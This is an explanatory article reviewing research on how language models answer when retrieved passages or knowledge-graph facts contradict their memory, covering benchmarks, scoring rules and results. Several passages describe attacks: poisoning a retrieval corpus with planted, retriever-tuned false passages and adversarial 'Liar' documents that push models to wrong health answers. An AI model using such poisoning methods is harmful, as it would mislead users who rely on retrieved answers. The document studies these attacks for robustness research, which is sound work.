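# How language models answer questions when sources conflict or mislead, and whether knowledge graphs help

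## How a language model answers from memory and from supplied text

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, which stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If someone asks it for the capital of France without supplying any text, it will answer Paris. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone are its *parametric knowledge*, and the answer it gives without any supplied text is its *closed-book answer*.

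Parametric knowledge is incomplete, especially for rarely mentioned facts, and it goes out of date. Events after training ends don't get into the weights unless someone retrains or edits the model. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose weights at that time held only information from before September 2021. Developers therefore often supply material with the question, such as web pages, passages from a company's manuals or facts from a database. This material is called *context*, and it can contradict the model's parametric knowledge. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*, and they use the same term when two pieces of context contradict each other.

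### Retrieval, step by step

The usual way to supply context is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever compares it with a collection of documents, which the developers have usually cut into short passages, and picks the passages that match best. Software puts those passages into the prompt with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its answer.

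The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. One neural network turned every piece into a list of numbers, a second network did the same for the question, and the retriever scored each passage by how well the two lists lined up. It kept the top few (five or ten in training). The language model then worked out how probable each answer was given each passage, and the system added up the results, with more weight for passages that had scored higher:

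p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum is over the selected passages, and its first factor measures how well each passage fits the question. No factor measures whether the passage is true. That probably mattered little when the passages came from Wikipedia, but it matters much more when they come from the open web.

On Natural Questions, a test set made from real Google queries, this system answered 44.5% of questions correctly, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison. It also answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it was still drawing partly on its weights. The developers could update its answers by replacing the document collection, without retraining the model.

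Many later systems are simpler. They combine an off-the-shelf retriever with a language model whose weights are left unchanged, and they put all the passages into one prompt. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested prompts with 5 to 100 passages in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. With this design, there is no longer an explicit sum over passages, and any weighing of one passage against another happens inside the model, where nobody can read it off.

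### Knowledge graphs

The context given to a model can include facts from a *knowledge graph*, which stores them as a network. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define the network's nodes as representing entities and its edges as representing relations between them, though they admit that the definition is contentious. For example, "Santiago is the capital of Chile" becomes one edge between two nodes. Written as subject, relation and object, that edge is a *triple*: (Santiago, capital of, Chile). Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph maintained by volunteers. A graph of that size doesn't fit into a prompt, so software selects a *subgraph*, the part relevant to the question. The simplest way to use the subgraph is to write its triples into the prompt as text, though there are several other ways to connect a graph to a model.

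Two properties of graphs cause problems for a model that reads them. A graph represents incomplete information by leaving out the edge, as Hogan and colleagues explain, so nothing marks the gap. A model that reads the subgraph gets only the edges that are there. A bare triple also has no date. The triple (France, currency, French franc) was true for a long time, and without a note of when it held, it looks exactly like a current fact.

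### One question, different contexts

Answering the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" requires two facts, (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro). The chain from the entity in the question to the answer, (Paris, France, euro), is called the *answer path*.

Suppose the retriever finds a passage saying that the euro replaced the franc in France. The passage matches what the model has in memory, the model answers "euro", and we can't tell from the answer which of the two it used.

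Now suppose the passage reads: "The currency of France is the French franc, which divides into 100 centimes." The model's closed-book answer is still the euro. If it answers "the French franc" when given this passage, the reply shows full *faithfulness to context*, meaning agreement with the supplied material, but lacks *factual correctness*, meaning agreement with the world.

When the prompt contains both passages, an instruction to follow the context does not determine the answer, because the passages support different answers. The model can pick one, report the disagreement, or decline to answer (*abstention*).

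In May 2024, Google added AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to its US search results, and an answer that was faithful to its source but false became international news. Fortune (2024) reported that one overview recommended eating "the right rocks" for their minerals, apparently based on a satirical article in the Onion. Another suggested that people whose cheese slid off their pizza should stir some glue into the sauce.

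Google explained what had happened in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web pages treated the question seriously. But a geology software company had republished the satire on its site, and the overview "faithfully linked" to it, in Google's words. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the other screenshots in circulation were fake.

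Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, open with the same episode and write that the model "knew better". That's likely, at least about rocks, but it is an inference, because Google's post doesn't report what the model would have answered without the web pages. The fixes Google described changed what the model reads and when it answers, rather than the model's own knowledge. The company improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-written content as sources, and restricted the kinds of query that trigger an overview.

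### Where an answer can be misled

The rocks case had both a bad source and a misleading question. "How many rocks should I eat?" presupposes that some number is right. A question's wording can mislead before the model reads any document. In the currency example, "Why did France go back to the franc?" similarly presupposes that France did so.

The instructions in the prompt can also cause failures. Many RAG systems tell the model to answer only from the context. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measured the effect of such an instruction on one model. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages, it answered 83.7% correctly, about six points more than with the passages the retriever normally supplied. The comparison is a little uneven because the no-passage runs needed a different instruction, and the experiment was small, but these limits are unlikely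 to explain why the model abstained every time. Under that instruction, the model used the context in place of its own knowledge, so it would have nothing to check the franc passage against.

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a context-memory conflict, a supplied passage contradicts what the model would answer on its own. In an inter-context conflict, several passages disagree with each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model, answering from its weights alone, gives different answers to different phrasings of the same question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this division.

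Passages can disagree without any of them being false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts within the context into six types. Besides misinformation, these are inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity conflicts. For example, passages on French prices in 1990 and today use different currencies, but the dates explain the difference. If the retriever returns a page about Paris, Texas, that page will also correctly give prices in dollars.

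The knowledge graph can also be faulty. Pham and Tran built a test set, GRACE, that keeps a question fixed and changes only the subgraph. For the currency question, their changes would remove the edge from France to the euro, replace it with an edge to a wrong currency, or keep the correct edge and add a wrong one.

The false sentence about the franc could have come from a 1995 guidebook that was right when it was printed, from a careless blogger last week, or from somebody who planted it so that a particular system would repeat it. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists outdated data, noisy human input, online misinformation and deliberate disinformation among the reasons why context is unreliable. The sentence can read the same whatever its origin, but the defences differ. A date is often enough to expose outdated material. A second source will often correct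 an honest mistake, because the mistake isn't aimed at a particular question. But an attacker can choose the question, write the passage to suit the retriever, and plant five copies so that the false answer appears to have support.

A model's memory can also be out of date. Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023. The training data of the ChatGPT version that Feng and colleagues described ended in September 2021, so the model could only have had the kuna as Croatia's current currency. An up-to-date passage about the euro would conflict with that memory, and the passage would be right.

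### Robustness has two sides

A model should reject the supplied passage when answering the Paris question but follow it when answering the Zagreb question, and any useful definition of robustness has to cover both cases. Under an earlier definition, which Cao and colleagues take from Yoran and colleagues (2024), a model is robust if relevant context improves its performance and irrelevant context does not hurt it. This definition does not cover context that is relevant but false, like the franc passage.

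Huang and colleagues fill the gap. They pair every question with a correct context and an incorrect one, and measure two probabilities:

- accuracy given true contexts, Pr(answer correct | context correct)
- accuracy given false contexts, Pr(answer correct | context incorrect)

Robustness here means that both are high. The ceilings differ, though. Accuracy with true contexts can in principle reach 100%, because the answer is there to read. With false contexts it can't exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, since a wrong passage doesn't help with a question the model could not answer anyway. (An abstention counts as a failure in both measures, which is one reason why other scoring rules exist.)

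Take a model that answers 60% of some set of questions correctly with no context. The arithmetic for three ways of using context is simple:

| Behaviour | True contexts | False contexts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all context | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Copies all context | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best possible | 100% | 60% | 80% |

A model that ignores every supplied document gets the highest possible score on false contexts, because no document can mislead it. But it can't learn from a document either, so it will keep giving the kuna as Croatia's currency even when the text reports the switch to the euro. The average column hides this weakness, since a model that ignores the context averages higher than one that copies it whenever closed-book accuracy is above one half. The scores on true and false contexts therefore have to be reported separately.

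Some published measures also fail to detect a model that ignores the supplied documents. Cao and colleagues score a system on how often retrieval leaves its answers at least as good as before, how often extra documents do no harm, and how little the order of the documents matters. A model that ignored every document and always gave the same answer to the same question would get full marks on all three. However, they also plot ordinary task performance next to these scores, which would expose such a model. All eleven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, scored above 75% on each measure with documents retrieved from ordinary collections such as Wikipedia.

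That fairly reassuring result depends on the documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions, giving them one document at a time. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the correct answer 81.6% of the time with no document, 93.9% with a helpful one, and 0.4% with the most damaging kind of adversarial document, which the study labels "Liar". GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did best with helpful documents but were about as vulnerable as the other models to adversarial ones. The same readiness to use a supplied document seems to explain both the improvement and the drop in accuracy.

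Relying on memory has a drawback too, since it can make answers less accurate when the supplied text is correct. Pham and Tran scored methods on GRACE by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the context, or leave the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 on correct subgraphs and between −57 and −74 when the edge to the answer was wrong. Astute RAG and GenRead, which start from the model's own knowledge, avoided most of that loss but scored only 40 and 1 on correct subgraphs. Without any context, the same model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, so a method that favors memory over the graph relies on a source that is wrong about as often as it is right. These are development data from researchers presenting a competing method, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

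## How tests create conflicts and score the answers

Most of the evidence about knowledge conflicts comes from conflicts that researchers built on purpose. For example, to test whether a passage can change a model's answer about a country's currency from "the euro" to "the franc", a researcher first asks the question with no context. She keeps the question only if the model answers "the euro", because otherwise it has no correct answer for the passage to overturn. She then finds or writes a passage that supports the answer "the franc", adds it to the prompt and asks again. If the model now answers "the franc", the passage probably caused the change. A careful researcher also asks the question with a true passage, to check whether adding any text would change the answer.

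### Where the false passage comes from

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the method that later tests built on. They took questions paired with passages that answered them, kept those whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the rest of the data set. Researchers call this *entity substitution*. For example, when they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, the model still answered "Germany". Because only the entity changes, any change in the model's answer is due to the substitution.

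Swapping in random names can produce strange passages, though. Human graders judged 84% of these altered passages fluent and found the intended answer in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for the original passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives an example where the swap made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving. A model may reject this passage because it has learned the right team, or only because it has learned that "Heartbreak Hotel" is not a football team. Longpre and colleagues also made nonsensical swaps deliberately. On questions close to the training data, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time when they replaced a number or date with a name.

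A language model can write a more coherent passage. For a question about why tree branches float, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write several paragraphs claiming that wood is magnetic and that early shipbuilders used magnetized wood. This avoids the clumsy sentence that might reveal the falsehood, but the new passage also differs from the original in length, style and amount of supporting evidence, so it is harder to tell which difference changed the answer. *Context-DPO* (2024) describes a compromise, which is to generate a passage from a true triple and then replace only the last entity.

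Some tests change the falsehood by degrees. ClashEval, which the next section covers, alters a correct value by increasing amounts. Longpre and colleagues varied how famous the substituted person was, in five steps of Wikipedia page views, and found that the model was more likely to adopt famous names when the question was close to its training data. Graded changes let researchers see roughly where the answer flips. But values further from the truth are also less plausible, and famous names appear more often in the training data, so the size of the change is never the only thing that varies.

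Real documents can conflict without being edited. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) found passages in ordinary search results that disagreed about how many countries belong to OPEC. One gave 14 as of May 2017, and the other gave 15 as of June 2018. Users encounter conflicts like this in practice, but real documents differ in date, source and wording all at once, and often neither is false. A correct document can also conflict with a model's memory only where the memory is wrong, so a test that uses correct documents selects questions that the model finds hard.

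Matched designs control for question difficulty by keeping the question fixed and changing only the context, as Pham and Tran's GRACE does with subgraphs. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a measure that fixes both the question and the entity it asks about, varies the passage, and counts how often the model still gives its original answer. A low count is hard to interpret because it could mean that the passage easily changes the model's answer or that the model had never learned the original answer.

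### RECALL, an early matched test

In *RECALL* (2023), Liu, Huang and colleagues used a matched design. They had ChatGPT write short paragraphs about scientific terms and about historical events taken from the knowledge graph EventKG. For each paragraph, ChatGPT also wrote a question and a false version of the answer. Four open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters then chose between the true and false answers.

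On the historical questions, the models averaged 61% with no paragraph, 94% with the original and 14% with the falsified one. On the scientific questions, they scored 33% with the falsified paragraphs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scientific edits often contradicted the rest of the paragraph, while a changed name or date fitted in. If they are right, the models scored higher on science because the edits were less convincing rather than because of greater scientific knowledge.

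They also falsified details that had nothing to do with the question, and accuracy on the historical questions stayed at 91%. Telling the models to trust their own knowledge over contradictory text made little difference. Accuracy rose from 14% to 17% when the answer in the text was false, but fell from 91% to 87% when only unrelated details were false. In one case, the paragraph gave the wrong dates for the trial of Joan of Arc but correctly named Pierre Cauchon as the judge. With the added instruction, one model switched from Cauchon to a man the paragraph didn't mention.

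### From answers to scores

*Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It is strict enough to reject a shortened name. When Longpre and colleagues asked a model who won the American League, it answered "the astros", which counts as wrong under exact match because the reference answer was "the Houston Astros".

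*Token-level F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Without the article, "astros" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so F1 is 2/3, which seems fair. But in another of their examples, the passage said "New Amsterdam" and the model answered "Amsterdam", which also gets 2/3 although it names a different city. Park and Lee instead accept any reply that contains a reference answer. This works better with models that give long replies, but a reply such as "France gave up the franc for the euro" contains both the false answer and the true one.

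Besides choosing a matching rule, the researcher has to decide which answer to look for. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer, while *false-answer adoption* is the share on which it gives the specific wrong answer that the context supports. Accuracy can fall without an equal rise in false-answer adoption, because a false passage can also lead a model to give some third answer. Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 such third answers after ordinary swaps and found that nearly half did not come from the passage.

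Their own main measure, the *memorization ratio*, is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers, so it excludes all other answers. If a model gives the original answer to 10 questions, the substitute to 10 and something else to 80, the ratio is 50%, while false-answer adoption is only 10%.

Studies of poisoning use the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. This is similar to false-answer adoption, but it often depends on the retriever as well as the model. If the retriever returns the planted passage for half of the questions, and the model gives the attacker's answer in 80% of those cases, the attack success rate is 40%. If the same passage were put straight into the prompt for every question, the rate would be 80%.

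None of these measures gives any credit for declining to answer. The *correct-minus-wrong score*, which Pham and Tran used for GRACE, does so indirectly, because a wrong answer costs a point and an abstention counts as zero. Take two systems that each get 100 questions:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 30 |
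| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 45 |

A has higher accuracy, but B has a higher correct-minus-wrong score. B gives 10 fewer correct answers than A but also 25 fewer wrong ones, so it is better whenever a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is surely true for questions about drug doses and less obviously true for film trivia. The correct-minus-wrong score assumes that one wrong answer cancels one correct answer, and a system that always abstains gets zero. The Qwen model that Pham and Tran tested scored slightly below zero when it answered from memory.

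### Faithful or correct

When the context is false, a test can score answers against either the context or the facts. FaithEval uses the context. Ming and colleagues gave its 4,900 questions to 18 models released by September 2024 and told them to use only the information in the context. The questions fall into three tasks. In the unanswerable task, they removed the answer from the passage. In the inconsistent task, they joined the original passage to an altered copy that supports a different answer. The counterfactual task consists of school science questions with passages that support a wrong option, like the one about magnetic wood.

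| Task | Questions | Reply that counts as correct | GPT-4o | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | "unknown" | 59.7% | 7.4% |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | "conflict" | 93.2% | 4.0% |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | the false answer in the passage | 47.5% | 60.8% |

GPT-4o scores far above Phi-3-medium, a much weaker model, in every row but the last. With no passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of those science questions correctly. Ming and colleagues call its drop to 47.5% a significant gap in faithfulness. But on a test of factual correctness, the same 47.5% would count as failures, because in those replies GPT-4o repeated the false passage.

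The choice of key can probably reverse a ranking. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists the counterfactual scores by model, with Phi-3-mini at 75.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 41.2%, and suggests that stronger models score lower because they rely more on their own knowledge. If a factual test used the same replies, Phi-3-mini could get at most 24.3% and GPT-4 Turbo at most 58.8%. (These are upper limits because some of the remaining replies may have picked a third option.)

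Researchers disagree about which behavior is desirable, and they don't use terms the same way. *Context-DPO* calls a reply "stubborn" if it sticks to the real-world fact when the passage contradicts it, and tries to train models not to do this. Park and Lee use "stubbornness" for keeping a correct answer when given a false document, and they count it as robustness. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) tested 15 systems and found that most of those more easily disturbed by noise were also better at answering from a context that contradicted their knowledge. The paper counts the first as a weakness and the second as a strength, but they may well be the same tendency.

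Which answer should count as correct depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a contract says wants the contract's answer, even if the contract gets a date wrong, but someone who asks a search engine about a medicine wants the truth. FaithEval's scoring is reasonable given its instruction, since a model that answers from memory hasn't followed it. However, a high counterfactual score shouldn't be read as evidence that a model resists misinformation.

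The unanswerable task depends on the same choice, though less visibly. A model that recalls the missing fact and states it correctly fails this task in FaithEval but would pass a factual test. That rule is right for some work. *Thomson* (2026) still uses FaithEval, but only the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, which it compares to how a lawyer must abstain when case materials are incomplete and notice when they contradict each other.

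### Abstaining and noticing conflicts

A high abstention score can be misleading too, because a model can get one by always abstaining. Park and Lee gave models five Wikipedia passages per question and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passages didn't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, Gemma 7B abstained on 52% of the unanswerable questions, the best result of the eight models, but it also abstained on 29% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer. Llama 2 7B wrongly abstained on only 0.7% of those answerable questions, because it almost never abstained (2.8%). GPT-4o-mini abstained on 44% of the unanswerable questions and gave a wrong answer to 54%.

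Park and Lee's second scenario adds what they call an adversarial passage, which is a close miss, such as a passage about the first Fields Medal for a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics. It is milder than the "Liar" documents in the health study above, which argue for a false answer. Park and Lee measured the share of previously correct replies that stayed correct after the addition. Gemma kept 84% on Natural Questions. The damage was greater when the correct reply was "unanswerable". Mistral 7B kept 49% of those replies, compared with 75% when the added passage was random.

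Finally, they inserted one model-written passage with a false answer among the five. When instructed to report conflicts, GPT-4o-mini reported 12% of them. Without that instruction, it kept its earlier correct answer 75% of the time and switched to the false one 16% of the time.

In FaithEval's inconsistent task, GPT-4o-mini detected 57% of conflicts. The layout of the passages probably explains much of the difference between this result and Park and Lee's, though the two tests also use different questions and prompts. FaithEval puts two versions of one passage together, while Park and Lee place a single dissenting passage among several others. A detection rate therefore needs to be reported with the arrangement that produced it. Asking a model to look for conflicts can also lower its accuracy on normal passages. When Ming and colleagues added their conflict instruction to such passages,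 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are best read as a record of how older models performed. Cao and colleagues got better results with newer models, but they did not plant any false information.

### Errors in the measurement

String matching also affects how abstentions are scored. FaithEval's strict rule accepts only the word "unknown", while its looser rule accepts a list of phrases. Under the looser rule, GPT-4o's score rises only from 59.7% to 59.9%, but Phi-3-medium's rises from 7.4% to 25.3%. Part of that increase presumably comes from real abstentions worded differently, but the list includes "not", which also appears in many replies that don't abstain. Park and Lee use string matching to decide which questions are unanswerable, so a passage containing "fourteen" can get the wrong label when the reference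 answer is "14".

A test built with language models may also favor those models. In FaithEval, GPT-4o wrote the passages, GPT-4o-mini checked whether they supported the intended answer, and both then took the test. A model might do better on passages it wrote, and the checker may have removed passages that it misread. The published scores don't suggest a large advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote none of the passages, beat GPT-4o on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, and both GPT models did poorly on the counterfactual task. People also checked the passages for the first two tasks. For the counterfactual task, Ming and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 68.9% of passages that contained the new answer word for word, and the gap remained.

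Expert labels avoid part of this problem. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, uses health collections annotated by experts. Labs also use specialized detection models to judge whether longer answers stick to their sources, but these models also make mistakes. Tamber, Bao and colleagues run a leaderboard based on such a detector. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, they cite the limitations of current detectors as a motivation for their newer work.

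What a model had already learned may be the hardest thing to measure. RECALL counts a question as known if the model picks the right answer without a paragraph, but each question has only two options. If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, a score of 61% means it had learned about 23% of the answers and guessed another 38% correctly. RECALL's headline figure for the historical questions is that false paragraphs misled the models on 83% of the questions they had answered correctly, but more than half of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The models clearly followed the text, but the figure doesn't show that the text overrode learned answers that often.

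Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, without asking for closed-book answers, so the model could have answered just by reading. The results varied greatly with how much the model had memorized. The memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training data, but 1.5% on questions with new answers. Testing only questions with new answers would suggest that the model nearly always answers from the passage rather than from memory.

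Memorized facts also distort tests with true passages, because a correct answer could come from memory or from the passage. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) controls for this with three sets of statements: some agree with the model's memorized facts, some contradict them, and some are about imaginary things. It then rewords the statements, for instance as hypotheticals, so that they no longer answer the question and the model should always abstain. A model that uses only the passage will abstain equally often on all three sets, while one that also draws on memory will abstain less often when the statement matches a memorized fact.

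## When one passage contradicts what the model knows

If the only passage in the prompt contradicts the answer a model would give without it, the model usually gives the passage's answer. It does so less often when it was confident of its own answer, when the question is about something famous, when the false claim is far-fetched, or when the passage is incoherent. These factors overlap, since models tend to be more confident about famous things, and most experiments vary only one or two of the factors.

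### ClashEval: the size of the error and the model's confidence

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models one document excerpt per question and changed the answer in the excerpt by varying amounts. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages in six domains.

| Domain | Questions | Source | Change to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | UpToDate, a medical reference site | ten multipliers, from 0.1 to 10 |
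| News | 238 | Associated Press, March 2024 | the same multipliers |
| Olympic records | 191 | Wikipedia | the same multipliers |
| Dates | 200 | Wikipedia | up to 100 years either way, in steps of 20 |
| Names | 200 | Wikipedia | slight, significant or comical |
| Locations | 200 | Wikipedia | slight, significant or comical |

The rows add up to 1,278 questions, though the paper's text gives 1,294. For names, a slight change turned "Bob Green" into "Rob Greene", a significant one into the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle", and a comical one into "Blob Lawnface".

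The main results cover the cases where either the model's closed-book answer or the excerpt was right, but not both.

| Model | Repeated a false excerpt | Kept its right answer | Accepted a true excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
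| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave a third answer. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but Opus repeated false excerpts only half as often. So a model can get better at resisting false text without getting worse at learning from true text, at least when some of the false claims are easy to recognize. (The paper also lists rates exactly half as large, such as 30.4% for GPT-4o. The arithmetic suggests that these average the two kinds of conflict with equal weight.)

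GPT-4o's 60.8% is an average over errors that the researchers chose, many of them absurd. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference page. Without an excerpt, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When the excerpt gave 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the excerpt gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it stayed with 20 mg. Across the test, models repeated the excerpt's value less often the further it was from the truth. So models are most likely to repeat modest errors, which users are also less likely to notice.

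Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability it assigned to the words of the answer it gave without the excerpt. More confident models switched to the excerpt's answer less often, with slopes between −0.1 and −0.45 depending on the domain. At those slopes, even going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the switching rate by at most 45 percentage points, and by only 10 in the domain with the shallowest slope.

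The models also seem to make poor use of their own confidence. Wu and colleagues tried a simple rule that compares the model's closed-book answer with its answer given the excerpt and takes the more probable one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. A second version raised it to 75.4% by comparing percentile ranks instead, because models tend to assign high probabilities to any answer they take from a supplied text. However, GPT-4o then kept a wrong answer despite a true excerpt more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1% (on the averaged scale).

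### Newer models and famous facts

One test suggests that newer models still follow a lone false statement. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) took 450 questions from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata triples, sorted them by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, and placed one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Popularity made little difference to four of the five models, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 94.7% of questions about obscure subjects and 72.0% of those about popular ones.

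In another version, the model first answered the question, and the next message said that a new source contradicted its answer. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, and all five models now kept their answers about popular facts more often than those about obscure ones. Llama's rate, for example, was 84.6% on the obscure questions and 53.8% on the popular ones. A model's confidence may therefore have more effect once its own answer is in the conversation.

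These rates aren't comparable with ClashEval's. Jeripity Venkata kept all 450 questions whether or not the model had the right answer, and some are about works that fewer than 100 people look up in a month. A model with no answer of its own has no reason to reject the sentence. The prompt also gave no hint that the sentence might be wrong, so a model could reasonably treat the task as a reading exercise. The study is a small preprint by one independent researcher, but its results fit the health study described earlier, in which GPT-5 was about as vulnerable to adversarial documents as other models.

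*Memory vs. Context?* ran a similar test on 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 prompts that gave a country the wrong capital. For countries that are mentioned often, 17 of the models were more likely to answer with the capital they had learned in training than they were for other countries. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern. It was trained on far more text than the older models, so it may have learned even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries well. The researchers also had to estimate how often each country appears in the training data from general word frequencies, which may not match the actual frequencies.

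Larger models kept the remembered answer more often for all six kinds of fact in the study, partly because small models sometimes had no answer to remember. Without context, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeated a false author, the passage had not overridden a remembered answer.

### How the passage is written

Tests based on entity substitution had seemed to show that models keep giving the answers they learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were just unconvincing. In one of their examples, the swap produced the statement that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the sentence supports.

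To build a more convincing contradictory passage, Xie and colleagues first asked each of eight models for an answer and a paragraph of background supporting it. They then chose a contrary answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one. One such passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a French government website and a royal palace as evidence. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped every question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background paragraph, because its first answer probably wasn't firm.

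When the prompt contained only two of these coherent passages, the models rarely kept their own answers on PopQA. The memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and below 5% for all five open models. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, it ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model kept its own answer, and most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer.

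Gullibility explains only part of this. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had answered wrongly, and GPT-4 had answered nearly half of PopQA wrongly, so some of the "contrary" passages were correct. For a question about the film *The Cardinal*, for example, the passage named the real producer. Their generated passages also cite authorities and repeat the claim, so they differ from the swapped ones in more than coherence.

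*Memory vs. Context?* tried to separate these factors. Replacing the one false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made the false answer more probable in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. The researchers then kept the single sentence but put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 points in several newer models. The plant paragraph also lowered the share in the smallest Pythia models, and true statements about other countries' capitals, put in the same place, lowered it at almost every Pythia size. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain why coherent passages made the false answer more probable in every model, and their supporting content probably matters. Rewording the question also changed the results,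 in one case by 95 points, so a rate measured with a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

### Conflicts with real documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real documents rather than artificial passages. They took six existing question sets, each with documents that contain the right answers, and looked for questions on which the model's memory was wrong.

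The researchers first collected closed-book answers, which the model gave without seeing the document. They then used a model trained to recognize equivalent answers to remove the correct ones. They also removed any answer that the document didn't contradict, such as one that was merely too general. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, this left 6,916 of 12,836 questions. Finally, they asked the remaining questions again with the document and sorted the replies into correct answers, repeats of the old wrong answer, and new wrong answers.

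The models repeated the old answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama 2 7B repeated it in 1.6% of cases on average, gave the correct answer in 77%, and gave a new wrong answer in 21%. It therefore misread the document much more often than it ignored it.

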